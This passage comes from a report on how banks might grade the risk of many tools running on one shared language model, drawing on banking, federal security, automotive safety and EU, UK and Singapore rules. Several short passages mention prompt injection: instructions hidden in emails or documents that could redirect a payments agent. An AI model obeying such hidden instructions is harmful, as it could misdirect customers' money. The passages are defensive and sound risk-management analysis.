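When the bank counts permission scope, meaning what the agent's account allows it to do, the invoice agent moves from the low tier to the high one. The bank can then review it as a high-tier agent or give it an account that can only read records, which would bring the tier back down. The second option is much cheaper, and the grading process brings it to the bank's attention.

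Reversibility determines how much time the bank has to catch a mistake. An employee can move a misdirected complaint to the right team the next morning, while the money from a wrongly released payment may be gone within minutes. A bank might therefore put more controls on an agent that makes small payments that can't be reversed than on one that proposes large payments for next week.

The credit memo tool is harder to assign to a tier. It looks harmless on transfer of agency, because it has no permissions and a person reads everything it writes. It stays in the high tier because large decisions depend on it and because loan officers can't catch a missing fact as easily as a wrong one.

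### Should human oversight lower a grade?

OSFI's ratings reflect risk before controls such as human checks. The OCC, by contrast, lets a bank count the degree of human oversight when it classifies a use.

The complaint sorter shows the danger of counting human review when grading a use. If the bank had given the sorter a low grade because staff reread every complaint, it would have done little monitoring and been unlikely to find out when staff stopped rereading them.

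The OCC's approach still makes some sense for agents. An agent that prepares a payment for an employee to send is doing a different job from one that sends the payment itself, and a grade that ignored the difference would be odd. (OSFI doesn't keep controls out entirely either. Its letter warns that a model used outside a production environment may deserve a higher rating than expected, because the usual controls may no longer reduce the risk.)

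A sensible compromise would be to count oversight only when software enforces it. If the payment system requires a second person's approval, the agent can't send money alone. A bank that relies on staff to read carefully should grade the use as though they sometimes won't.

Even enforced approval can become a formality. Morrison Foerster describes two kinds of oversight in the framework. With a "human in the loop", a person approves an output before anyone uses it. With a "human on the loop", a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The bank may adjust the level of involvement to the consequences, autonomy, reversibility and volume of the use. Volume is easy to neglect, but an employee who approves 400 payments in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each one, even without breaks, and may not catch much at that speed.

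### The state examiners' guide

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the association of state banking regulators, announced its AI Supervisory Framework on 16 September 2026, seven weeks before the OCC published its own guide. According to the press release carried by Targeted News Service, the framework helps state examiners assess the use and risks of AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial institutions.

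The guide has wide reach because state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). Pape describes the guide's contents as questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The guide also covers generative AI (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026). By November, state regulators were making AI oversight part of routine supervision and giving banks expectations for documenting how they use AI (PYMNTS, *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process*, 2026).

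A state-chartered bank benefits from keeping a record of each use, whether or not it also grades the underlying model. An examiner will learn little about how the bank uses AI from an inventory with a single line for "language model".

### What counts as one use

A bank that grades uses has to decide where one use ends and the next begins, and the choice can change the grade. Suppose an agent handles refunds across five regions and the bank puts its exposure at $4 million. If the bank instead lists it as five regional agents with $800,000 each, each falls below the example bank's $1 million threshold for small exposures, even though the system and its total exposure are the same.

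This can happen unintentionally, since five regional managers might each set up an agent and fill in the form honestly. A rule requiring the bank to add together uses with the same purpose would deal with this example, but staff would need to agree on what "the same purpose" means.

Open-ended assistants cause the opposite problem, because one entry can cover almost anything an employee types. The OCC's framework suggests a partial answer. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may document what a system is for, what it is not for, who or what may invoke it, which data it may reach, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. A reviewer can at least grade an entry such as "general assistance for staff, excluding anything about a customer's credit," though staff might not respect the exclusion.

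### Can each grade account for what the uses share?

The main objection to grading each use separately is that the grades don't reflect what the uses have in common. Even 50 correct grades would not show the example bank its risk of a common-cause failure.

Supporters can reply that a bank should count connections as one more factor in each use's grade. The OCC's list already includes interdependencies, and OSFI expects the full inventory to record a model's dependencies. A tool that feeds credit memos would then score higher than a tool that feeds nothing, and the bank wouldn't have to grade the language model itself.

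This works well when one use feeds another. If the example bank had known that meeting notes ended up in credit memos, it could have raised the meeting tool's tier. A fuller review might then have tested whether the tool leaves out remarks like the one about the haulage company's biggest customer.

Adding points for reliance on the shared model works badly for a defect in that model, because all 50 uses rely on it and get the same extra points. On the sample scorecard, a use needs 50 points to reach the medium tier. Suppose the 40 low-tier uses score between 15 and 35. If the bank adds 10 points, the highest of them reaches 45 and none changes tier. If it adds 35, all 40 move up to medium and the bank loses the light review it wanted from separate grades. If it adds 25, only those that already scored 25 or more move up, even though they rely on the shared model no more than the others do.

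A bank could instead vary the points by how badly a given defect would affect each use. A fault in reading figures matters for credit memos but hardly at all for slogans. This is a better design, but the bank has to do some study of the model itself to learn which defects are likely.

The reply gets weaker still when each use has a different owner. The OCC's framework envisages use-case owners, and separate ownership helps because the person who runs a tool usually knows most about what it is for. But that person may know little about anyone else's tools. The owner of the meeting tool can list the language model it runs on and the calendar it reads, but cannot see a colleague paste the notes into a credit memo. The owner of the credit memo tool may well know about the pasted notes. The meeting tool's grade can rise only if one owner tells the other, and neither is responsible for doing so.

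Grades also go out of date without any change that an owner would notice. Suppose the bank graded its credit memo tool in January, when no other high-tier use relied on the shared model, and added the payments agent in June. On the earlier figures, the chance that one defect causes two serious failures in the same year rises from zero to about 1%, though the credit memo tool's owner has done nothing to prompt a new assessment. A supplier update should prompt one, since OSFI lists version updates among the changes banks should monitor, but a colleague's new use of the same model may not.

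Owners also have a reason to leave connections out. If the meeting tool's owner declared its connection to lending, the higher tier would bring that owner more documents and a longer wait, while the lending team would get most of the benefit. And no single owner is responsible for the $2 million that the bank could lose if all 40 low-tier uses failed together.

A central team can fix much of this. If the owners of 50 uses each list four components, such as the model, the document store, the account and the main source of text, the team can sort the 200 entries to see which uses share components. Each new use adds only four entries. Asking each owner to judge links to the other 49 uses would require 2,450 judgments, many of them guesses. Both regulators leave room for such a team. OSFI wants an enterprise-wide inventory, and Morrison Foerster notes that internal reports under the OCC's framework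 may cover concentrations, although the OCC does not require banks to aggregate AI risk.

Canada's exemption for negligible risk could leave the central list missing a lot of information. OSFI's minimum record for an exempt model omits its dependencies and version, which appear only in the full inventory. If the example bank exempted all 40 of its low-tier uses, it would have complete records for only the other ten. After a faulty update, staff might have to read 40 descriptions, some of them vague, to find out which tools ran on the new version. Adding the underlying model and its version to the short record would fix most of this problem with very little extra work.

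With those fields, the bank would know that 50 uses share one model and which owners to call when it fails. The bank would still have no grade for the model itself, so nobody would have decided how thoroughly to test it before the next update.

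## The case for grading the shared model itself

The example bank could fill that gap by giving its language model its own tier. Under the highest-use rule, a shared component takes the tier of its most demanding use. The bank's model drafts credit memos and runs the payments agent, so it would go in the high tier even though it also writes slogans. Under the total-reliance rule, the tier reflects everything that depends on the component, even if each use is small.

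Both rules put the example bank's model in the high tier, but they can place other models in different tiers. Suppose the bank moved its 40 low-tier uses to a second, cheaper model. Under the highest-use rule, that model would be in the low tier because all its uses are low-tier. Under the total-reliance rule, the bank would count the $2 million it could lose if all 40 uses failed together, which is twice the amount it treats as a small exposure.

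Some of the firms that grade each pairing of a model and a use already follow something close to the highest-use rule, according to Kiritz and colleagues. But no bank supervisor appears to have adopted the rule in its strict form. SR 26-2, the OCC's framework and Canada's E-23 all leave the method to the bank. The best-developed versions of the rule come from US government computer security and car electronics.

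### The high-water mark in federal computer systems

Most US federal agencies grade their computer systems under *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For each type of information on a system, the agency first considers three kinds of loss. Someone might disclose the information without permission (a loss of confidentiality), alter or destroy it without permission (integrity), or make it unavailable to the people who need it (availability).

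The agency rates the impact of each loss as low, moderate or high. After a low-impact loss, the agency can still do its main jobs, though less well. A high-impact loss could stop it from doing at least one of them.

The system then takes the highest rating for each kind of loss, which NIST calls the high-water mark. In a formula, the system's security category (SC) is

SC = {(confidentiality, max *c*), (integrity, max *i*), (availability, max *a*)}

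where *c*, *i* and *a* stand for the ratings of each type of information on the system, and "max" picks the highest. One of NIST's examples is a system that a contracting office uses for large purchases:

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive contract information | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Routine administrative information | Low | Low | Low |
| The whole system | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

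Under a companion standard, FIPS 200, the agency again takes the highest of the three ratings as the system's overall level, which here is moderate. That level determines which of three sets of security controls the agency starts from. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* lists the sets and allows agencies to tailor them, although some minimum set is mandatory. The office's routine paperwork starts with moderate protection because it shares a system with contract secrets.

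Two footnotes in FIPS 199 are closer to the bank's problem. One requires agencies to protect password files and network routing tables at the level of the most critical information on the system. These are shared components, and the footnote is almost exactly the highest-use rule. In the other, NIST accepts that running programs could have security categories of their own, but "in the interest of simplification" it assumes that the ratings for the information already cover the worst case. An agency therefore sets the level without examining the software. A bank could do the same with a language model, since it needs only a list of uses to apply the highest-use rule.

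The high-water mark assumes that an intruder who gets in through a system's least important part may be able to reach its most important one. That reasoning fits the example bank's shared accounts and memory very well, since the fraudster who planted false account details got in through a low-tier email tool. It fits a defect in the model less well, because a model can misread figures in brackets without any intrusion, and FIPS 199 defines integrity in terms of unauthorized changes.

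Within the US government, national security systems follow a separate instruction, *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), from the Committee on National Security Systems. It adopts the three ratings of FIPS 199 but rejects the single overall level of FIPS 200. The committee's reasons are that separate ratings let agencies match controls to risks more specifically and leave them less tailoring to do afterwards.

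The high-water mark can also be too low. In another NIST example, a power plant's control system holds sensor readings, whose disclosure would do no harm, and administrative records, whose disclosure would do a little, so the high-water mark for confidentiality is low. The plant's managers raise the rating to moderate because a breach could also expose how the control system works. Neither type of information justified the higher rating, and a bank that graded a shared model only by its most demanding use could similarly miss a risk that no single use reveals.

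### Proving independence in car software

Car makers face a version of the bank's problem when one computer runs both safety software and ordinary software. ISO 26262, the international standard for automotive functional safety, grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Software with no safety role needs only normal quality management.

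ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guide from the German electrical industry's association, describes two ways to build such a computer. In a "Maximum ASIL" design, developers build everything to the highest level that any part requires. In a "Mixed ASIL" design, they build each part to its own level and show that the less trusted parts can't interfere with the more trusted ones. If they mix levels without showing this, the whole is only as trustworthy as its least trusted part. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard behind ISO 26262, likewise assigns software that serves several safety levels to the highest of them unless the design shows adequate independence.

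That proof can save a lot of work. *Freedom from Interference* (2021), a paper by TASKING, which sells tools for producing such proofs, describes a control unit with 150 software components, of which only 14 matter for safety. Without the proof, the other 136 inherit the safety level of the 14. The proof isn't easy, because the unit has more than 1,000 connections between components.

Engineers have to consider three kinds of interference, and each has a rough equivalent at the example bank.

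| Kind | In a car | At the example bank |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | One program overwrites another's data | A note saved by the marketing tool turns up in a credit memo |
| Timing | One program ties up the processor | A huge batch of marketing drafts uses up the bank's quota, so the payments agent has to wait |
| Communication | One program sends another faulty data | An employee pastes an unreliable summary into a credit memo |

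Engineers can either prevent each kind of interference or detect it in time to keep the car safe. To prevent one program from overwriting another's data, they can use a hardware unit that blocks access to the wrong part of memory. To detect overwriting, they can store a second copy of the data with every bit reversed and compare the two copies before using either. ZVEI adds that the mechanism separating the parts must itself meet the highest safety level on the computer.

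The engineers must then analyze how failures could spread. Analog Devices' *Freedom from interference control of mixed ASIL criticalities*, a chipmaker's engineering blog post, describes a resource-intensive search through every part of the design for faults that could cross from ordinary functions into safety ones. The engineers must also check components at the same level, because these can disturb each other in ways that violate a safety requirement, according to Electronic Design's *Protect Software Components From Interference In ISO 26262 Systems*.

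### Could two uses of one language model pass?

The example bank could probably show some of this for its marketing and credit memo tools. Separate stores of notes would deal with memory, and separate quotas would deal with timing. The bank would need evidence from the supplier about whatever happens on the supplier's servers. Pasted text is harder, because a technical barrier between the tools won't necessarily stop an employee from carrying it across.

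If the bank managed all three, it would have shown that the marketing tool can't disturb the credit memo tool, but not that the tools fail independently. A supplier's update could still make both misread brackets on the same day. ISO 26262 distinguishes these two claims. Freedom from interference means that one part's failure can't cause another's, and independence also rules out a common cause. Part 9 of the standard treats the criteria for letting parts coexist and the analysis of dependent failures as separate topics (ISO, 2018). Two uses of one language model might achieve freedom from interference, but they can't be independent with respect to defects in the model.

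Freedom from interference is enough to keep the marketing tool in a low tier, because the tool does no high-tier work and only has to avoid disrupting the tools that do. But the language model writes the credit memos, and isolating the marketing tool doesn't change that. The car rules therefore support a high tier for the model. Of the 50 uses, they support a high tier only for those that the bank can't show to be separate, and a low tier for the rest.

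Car engineers reach a high safety level mainly by controlling how they develop the software. ZVEI notes that "Maximum ASIL" designs have trouble with software from outside suppliers, because the car maker often doesn't know how the supplier developed it or can't influence the process. Mixed designs allow such software as long as it has no safety role. A bank that followed this precedent strictly would keep a licensed language model away from credit memos and payments altogether.

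Bank supervisors have been less strict about models bought from vendors. For the models it covers, the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 accepts that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods. A bank should still try to understand the model's design and development data, and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. If the example bank applied this approach to its language model, a high tier would lead the bank to test the model more but would not change how the model is built.

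### Adding up the small uses

The total-reliance rule adds up what the bank would lose in each use if the shared component failed, whereas the highest-use rule counts only the largest of those losses. For the 40 low-tier uses, the sum is $2 million and the largest loss is $50,000.

A plain sum is pessimistic because few defects would affect every use. If a defect affected half of the 40 uses, the bank would lose $1 million, which equals its threshold. The bank could get a more realistic figure by adding up only the uses that a given defect could plausibly affect, such as those that read numbers. A dollar total also doesn't reflect purpose, so a tiny use that feeds a regulatory report would barely change the sum. A bank that likes the total-reliance rule would probably do best to work out the tier both ways and take the higher one.

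American supervisors give this idea some support, though seemingly not for language models. The Federal Reserve guidance includes advice on aggregate risk that covers reliance on common methods, and 50 uses of one language model would be a very clear case of that, but the guidance excludes generative AI. It also doesn't say that aggregate risk should affect any tier, so a bank could meet the advice with a paragraph in a report to its board.

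The OCC's framework for examiners, which covers generative AI, disclaims "any requirement to aggregate SI risk". This could mean that a bank needn't add up any of the risks its AI uses have in common, or only that it needn't produce a single total for AI, because those risks belong in the totals it already keeps for credit, operations and compliance.

The narrower reading fits the rest of the document better. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category, and hopes the framework will help banks link AI risks to their firm-wide risk management. A grand total would also be a poor measure of shared reliance. Fifty uses spread over five suppliers' models could have the same total as fifty uses of one model, but they are much less likely to fail together. The total-reliance rule calls for a separate total for each shared component, which the OCC neither requires nor discourages.

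### How regulators grade critical suppliers

Financial regulators already assess a form of total reliance, at the level of the technology supplier rather than the model. In the European Union, they do so under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), regulators can designate a supplier as critical based on its systemic importance, its role in essential financial activities, and how easily its customers could find an alternative. A supplier can therefore be critical even if none of its individual contracts is large.

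These criteria consider what customers use the service for as well as how many customers there are, so a model that every bank in Europe used only to write slogans might not qualify. The sample scorecard described earlier has no equivalent of the test of alternatives, and it seems worth adding one. If the example bank could move its payments agent to another supplier's model within an hour, a failure would do it much less harm than if the move took three months of testing.

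Once a supplier is designated, a lead overseer can demand information from it, inspect it and make recommendations. In some circumstances the supplier can face financial penalties. Banks stay responsible for managing their own suppliers.

The European authorities designated 19 suppliers in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't on the list and still aren't. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, suggested that AI companies were interested in joining, but Business Quarter reports no timetable.

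The United Kingdom has a similar regime for "critical third parties", meaning suppliers whose failure could hit many financial firms at once. Nikhil Rathi, who runs the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), explained the regime by saying that when the same providers serve thousands of firms, "a single failure can reverberate across ..." (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*). The first four designations, which took effect in July 2026, were Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer, and the government expects the total to stay small.

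Regulators have designated Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all make AI models, but no company whose main business is developing AI models has been through either process. Claims Journal's *UK to Regulate Cloud Service Providers Microsoft, Google And Others* (2026) describes the three companies as cloud providers, and the UK chose them for that business. UK oversight covers only specific systemic services, so it doesn't automatically extend to a language model that the same company sells.

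That may change, because financial firms increasingly depend on outside AI for important work. A Bank of England and FCA survey found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems, according to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. The figure doesn't show how many of those systems share a supplier, which would matter most for designation. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported growing recognition that advances in AI may require more attention to dependence on outside technology providers. The European Central Bank has gone further and advised financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and to arrange fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance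 aux géants de l’IA*.

A bank whose mapping lists everything that would stop if a supplier failed has most of what it needs to apply the total-reliance rule. It can use the same list to set the model's tier.

The supplier regimes offer weaker support on what reviewers should check. DORA and the UK rules are about resilience, especially whether a service keeps running and recovers quickly. A supplier could do very well on that while its model reported a borrower's losses as profits, and a fallback model wouldn't help until someone noticed the mistake. The regimes show that regulators accept total reliance as a reason for closer scrutiny, but a bank would still have to test the model's answers itself.

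### Over-review and ways around the rules

Supporters of grading by use will object that a high tier for the shared model would raise the tier of harmless uses too. The strength of this objection depends on whether the uses inherit the model's tier. If all 50 do, the bank again needs full reviews even for slogans and meeting notes, with the 12,000 hours of work calculated earlier. If the high tier applies only to the model, the bank adds one full review and more testing after each update.

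Neither rule requires a use to inherit the model's tier, but in practice it might. A manager who sees "high-tier model" on a form could easily ask for high-tier paperwork to be safe. The bank would have to state in its policy that the tier applies only to the model, and would need some evidence of separation to justify that.

The highest-use rule also gives teams a reason to understate how they use a model. Suppose the lending team wants to be the first to use the bank's second, cheaper model for serious work. An honest description would move that model to the high tier and trigger a full review, which might delay the team by months. Calling the new tool "document summarization" would avoid the delay. Grading by use creates the same temptation, but under the highest-use rule one vague entry also keeps a model that other teams rely on in too low a tier.

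Splitting is easier to deal with. If dollar exposure alone decides the tier, listing the refund agent as five regional agents still gets it under the threshold with the highest-use rule, because that rule counts only the largest of the five. The total-reliance rule prevents this by adding the five together.

A team could instead list "marketing's assistant" and "lending's assistant" as two models when both run on the same one. The bank can catch this by asking whether a single update from the supplier would change both. If it would, they belong under one entry. If lending has moved to a different supplier's model, two entries are correct and the two teams are less likely to fail together, although the bank then has two models to test.

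### A high tier and a particular task

A tier records how closely the bank should review a model, not what the review found or whether the model does a given job well. Employees may forget this and take "The model has passed a high-tier review" as permission to use it for anything, including tasks that nobody tested.

The tier also stops helping validators set priorities. The example bank's only language model would stay in the high tier for as long as it had one serious use. Validators would know to test it thoroughly, but not which of its abilities to test or which of the 50 uses to look at first.

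A bank could get more information by copying the national security systems and keeping several ratings for the model instead of one. Each would be as high as the most demanding use required. The ratings in this table are invented:

| What the bank needs from the model | Use that sets the rating | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reading financial figures correctly | Credit memos | High |
| Being available at all hours | Payments agent | High |
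| Sending complaints to the right team | Complaint sorter | Medium |
| Writing in the bank's usual style | Marketing copy | Low |

This is still the highest-use rule, but it gives validators a prioritized list of things to test. If an update changed only the model's writing style, a light check could be enough, while a change in how the model handles tables of figures would call for a full one.

Even so, a review of the model alone would miss some errors. The bank could test the model on financial figures for months and never learn that incomplete meeting notes end up in credit memos, as they did for the haulage company. Someone would have to look at how loan officers put their memos together to find that out.

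## The case for reviewing the shared model once and each use on top

Two-layer review would give that job to someone who studies only the credit memo tool. A separate team would already have tested the language model once for all 50 uses. The credit memo reviewer could rely on that team's findings on matters such as data security and spend their time on loan files and loan officers.

The bank still needs a tier for the model, which determines how thorough the shared review is, and a tier for each use, which determines how much additional testing that use gets. The marketing tool can therefore run on a high-tier model and get only a light check of its own.

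### The procedure

The bank first gives the model its own entry in the inventory, listing the supplier, the exact version, the settings and the person responsible. Each of the 50 uses has a shorter entry that links to the model's entry, so one search finds every tool that runs on a given version. Shared accounts, document stores and agent memories need their own entries too.

Separate entries would also settle a question that ASIFMA (2026), an Asian trade association for financial firms, raised with Singapore's regulator. ASIFMA said it was unclear whether several agents running on one AI system each needed an entry, and feared "an unmanageable inventory". Under two-layer review, the system gets one full entry and each agent gets a short one. ASIFMA also wanted lower-risk uses to need only minimal details, which seems reasonable as long as those include the model's name and version.

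The shared review then covers whatever the uses have in common. Reviewers look at the supplier's finances, its security and what it does with the bank's data. They find out whether the bank can stay on one version and for how long, because test results are much less useful if the supplier can suddenly replace the model. They also look for general failures, such as inventing facts, leaving things out of long documents, or obeying instructions a stranger has hidden in an email.

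Next, the reviewers publish the conditions under which their findings hold, for everyone at the bank who wants to build on the model. The owner of a tool has to be able to check each condition, so "use the model responsibly" won't do. The conditions and findings in this table are invented:

| Condition | What the shared review found | Does the credit memo tool meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool runs on version 4.1 | Reviewers tested only this version | Yes |
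| Documents have at most 60 pages | The model left out more from longer documents | No, some loan files have 200 pages |
| Something other than the model checks figures in brackets | The model sometimes read losses as profits | Not yet |
| The tool can't send money or messages on its own | Hidden text in a document could change what the model did | Yes |

A tool that doesn't meet a condition may still be usable. The lending team could split its long files into parts, or test the model on 200-page files and show that it works on them. For the bracketed figures, ordinary software could compare each number in the memo with the borrower's accounts. The payments agent doesn't meet the last condition because it is built to release payments, so its reviewers would have to test it against hidden instructions themselves or add a separate check before any payment to a new account.

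After checking the conditions, the reviewer of each use tests whatever is specific to that use. If the model writes slogans, this could mean reading a few of them, but credit memos require a proper trial on the bank's own loan files.

When the supplier changes the model, the shared team repeats its tests and revises the conditions, and the owners then retest their uses, starting with the high tier. If the new version fails the shared tests, the bank can stay on the old one, provided the supplier still offers it, and nobody has to retest 50 tools. (A bank might sensibly reverse the order when it switches versions. It could test the payments agent first but move the meeting tool to the new version first, so that any surprise turns up in meeting notes.)

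### What the credit memo review can borrow

How much work the bank saves depends on how much evidence the second review can take from the first. These findings, again invented, show where the line falls for the credit memo tool:

| Finding from the shared review | Can the credit memo review rely on it? |
|---|---|
| The supplier encrypts the bank's data and deletes it after 30 days | Yes, if the tool uses the same contract and connection |
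| The bank can stay on one version for a year | Yes, on the same terms |
| The model sometimes misreads figures in brackets | Yes, as a weakness to guard against |
| The model copied 99.9% of figures correctly from clean, typed accounts | No, because many of the bank's loan files are poor scans |
| Test readers found the model's summaries clear | No, because a clear summary can still leave out a customer's warning |

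Security findings carry over because they concern the supplier's systems and the bank's connection to them, which are the same whether the model is writing a slogan or a credit memo. They don't cover anything added for a particular use. If the credit memo tool also has a document store, reviewers have to check in the second review whether too many employees can open it.

A failure in the shared tests is much stronger evidence of how the model will perform in a particular use than a success is. If the model misread brackets in those tests, the lending team should assume it will misread them in loan files too. If it read every bracket correctly, it could still misread some in loan files, which contain layouts that the shared tests didn't.

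A small drop in accuracy per figure can greatly increase the share of memos with errors. Suppose a credit memo contains 40 figures and the model copies each one correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors. About 4% of memos will then have at least one wrong figure (1 − 0.999⁴⁰). If accuracy falls to 99% on scanned files, the share rises to about 33% (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). A reviewer who saw only the 99.9% result from the shared review could easily approve a tool that makes errors in a third of the memos it writes from scanned files.

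The bank therefore has to measure accuracy on its own files, and this takes a fairly large sample. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen memos and find no serious error, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such memos contain one. If they check only 30 and find none, they can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 10%. The shared review can't supply those memos because it didn't use the lending team's instructions, documents or staff.

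Reusing the shared team's evidence also creates a new common cause of failure. If that team wrongly concludes that the model reads brackets correctly, 50 owners may rely on that conclusion. The reviewers of high-tier uses should probably repeat a few of the shared tests, even though this reduces the work saved.

### The precedent in car parts

The car industry has a formal version of this arrangement. A chipmaker may want to sell the same chip for brakes, steering and airbags before it knows which cars will use it. The car safety standard ISO 26262 lets it develop the chip as a "safety element out of context". Part 10 of the standard gives guidance on doing this for whole systems, for hardware and for software.

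The chipmaker first writes down assumptions about the cars that will use the chip. These include the safety requirements the chip will have to meet, the safety level, and what the rest of the car will do if the chip reports a fault. It then develops and tests the chip against those assumptions, which it also gives to buyers, usually in a safety manual.

Each car maker has to confirm that the assumptions are true of its own design. Suppose the chip reports a memory fault within 10 milliseconds, and the chipmaker assumed that the car can tolerate a delay of 50. The chip is fine for a braking system that tolerates 60 milliseconds but not for a steering system that tolerates only 5, however good the chipmaker's tests were. For the steering system, the car maker has to change its design, get the chip changed, or show that the mismatch doesn't affect safety.

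The example bank's conditions correspond to the chipmaker's assumptions, and the lending team to the car maker. The 200-page loan files are like the steering system because the shared findings may be sound and still not apply to them.

The precedent fits less well in how the part is made. The chipmaker follows the safety standard from the start and designs the chip to meet the assumed requirements. The supplier of a language model didn't design it to meet a bank's requirements for credit memos, so the bank has to work out the conditions by testing the finished product. Part 8 of ISO 26262 has a separate procedure for qualifying existing software, in which a company tests the software against a written specification and shows that it suits the intended use. That is closer to the bank's position, although nobody has a complete specification of what a language model should do.

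A chip in a finished car also stays the same unless someone replaces it, but a supplier can change a language model while the bank is using it. The bank therefore has to confirm its conditions repeatedly.

### Singapore's guidelines

On 13 November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk that could accommodate separate reviews of a shared model and each of its uses. *Singapore*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, gives the definitions. A model is a method that turns assumptions and input data into outputs such as estimates or recommendations. A system can combine one or more models with other machine-based parts, and a use case is the specific real-world context in which a firm applies a model or system.

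MAS proposed that firms keep an inventory of their AI "use cases, systems or models" and assess the risk materiality of each, before and after controls. The assessment would cover at least impact, complexity and reliance. Because the proposal says "or", the example bank could assess its language model and then each of its 50 uses, but it could also assess only one level and argue that it had followed the text.

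Of the proposed factors, complexity depends mostly on the model, so the shared team can judge it once. Impact and reliance depend on how the model is used. For example, a credit memo has more impact than a slogan, and a loan officer who rereads the accounts relies on the memo less than one who doesn't.

Most of ASIFMA's members objected to complexity as a main factor because, as the OCC also argues, a simple tool can be riskier than a complex one. They also complained that MAS had classed all AI agents as complex, which makes the factor less useful for telling agents apart. Two-layer review makes this objection much weaker, because complexity can lengthen the shared review without pushing the marketing tool into a higher tier.

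The association also complained that MAS used "use case", "model" and "system" interchangeably even though "risk is determined by AI usage, not the AI model". The objection to mixing the terms is well founded, and a bank that blurred them could hardly run two-layer review. But the claim about risk goes too far, since a common-cause failure can start in the shared model.

Two other parts of the proposal help connect the layers. According to Baker McKenzie, MAS wanted a firm's controls on bought-in AI to be adequate for the risk of whatever "uses or depends on" it. For a model with several uses, this comes close to the highest-use rule, because controls adequate for credit memos will normally be adequate for slogans too. MAS also wanted firms to review their aggregate risks across all AI from time to time, which the OCC doesn't require.

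MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and that firms can phase them in. Firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the earlier date covers oversight and risk management systems, and the later one covers life cycle controls and capabilities. If the final sections follow the proposal, a bank would need its inventory and materiality assessments a year before it needed the full testing and supplier controls. That order suits two-layer review, since the bank has to know which uses share a model before it can divide the testing. Agents may get more attention later, because MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what additional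 guidance would help.

Large banking groups already want something like a second layer for a different reason. ASIFMA says that many parent companies develop AI tools and keep an inventory centrally, and it asked MAS to let local firms rely on that work if they adapt it appropriately. A parent could review the shared model once for the whole group, and each subsidiary could check its own uses. Those checks would also address OSFI's concern that a parent's rating may not reflect a subsidiary's risk.

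### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates models and their uses separately. It places one set of duties on providers of general-purpose models and another on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used to assess a person's creditworthiness.

| What the duties cover | Who has them | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | The model's supplier | Article 53: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content | 2 August 2025 |
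| General-purpose model with systemic risk | The model's supplier | Article 55: model evaluations, work to reduce systemic risks, reports of serious incidents, cybersecurity | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk system, such as credit scoring | The system's "provider" | Articles 8–17 and 43: risk management, data quality, records, human oversight, accuracy, an assessment before use | 2 December 2027 |
| Use of a high-risk system | The "deployer", here the bank | Articles 26 and 27: following the instructions, monitoring, and for credit scoring an assessment of effects on people's rights | 2 December 2027 |

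Suppliers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The duties for credit scoring were due to apply in August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

Under the EU AI Act, a bank that puts a general-purpose model to a high-risk use bears most of the responsibility for that use. If the bank builds a credit-scoring tool on a licensed model and puts the tool into service under its own name, it is the tool's provider as well as its deployer. Under Article 25, it also becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a ready-made general assistant to credit scoring. The model's supplier keeps its own duties under Article 53 but doesn't have to show that the model scores borrowers accurately.

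The original provider of the repurposed assistant must cooperate with the bank and give it the necessary information, unless that provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service could therefore leave the bank with all the provider's duties and much less help. Article 53 still entitles companies that build on a general-purpose model to the information they need to understand its capabilities and limitations, subject to protection for trade secrets.

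The EU's high-risk category doesn't match the example bank's high tier. The category for credit covers only "natural persons", so a memo about a haulage company falls outside it, while a memo about a self-employed driver may fall inside. Article 6 exempts some tools that only do preparatory work, but not tools that profile people, as a memo that evaluates a driver's finances probably does. AI for detecting financial fraud is excluded from the credit category, and a payments agent isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A bank that gave full reviews only to the uses on that list would give light reviews to both of the example bank's high-tier uses.

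The model-level duties also leave a gap, because they are meant to deal with copyright, large-scale dangers and basic documentation. A supplier could meet all of them with a model that reads bracketed losses as profits. The example bank could start its shared review from the supplier's documents, but it would have to run its own tests for the things that matter to a bank.

### Is the shared review too general to matter?

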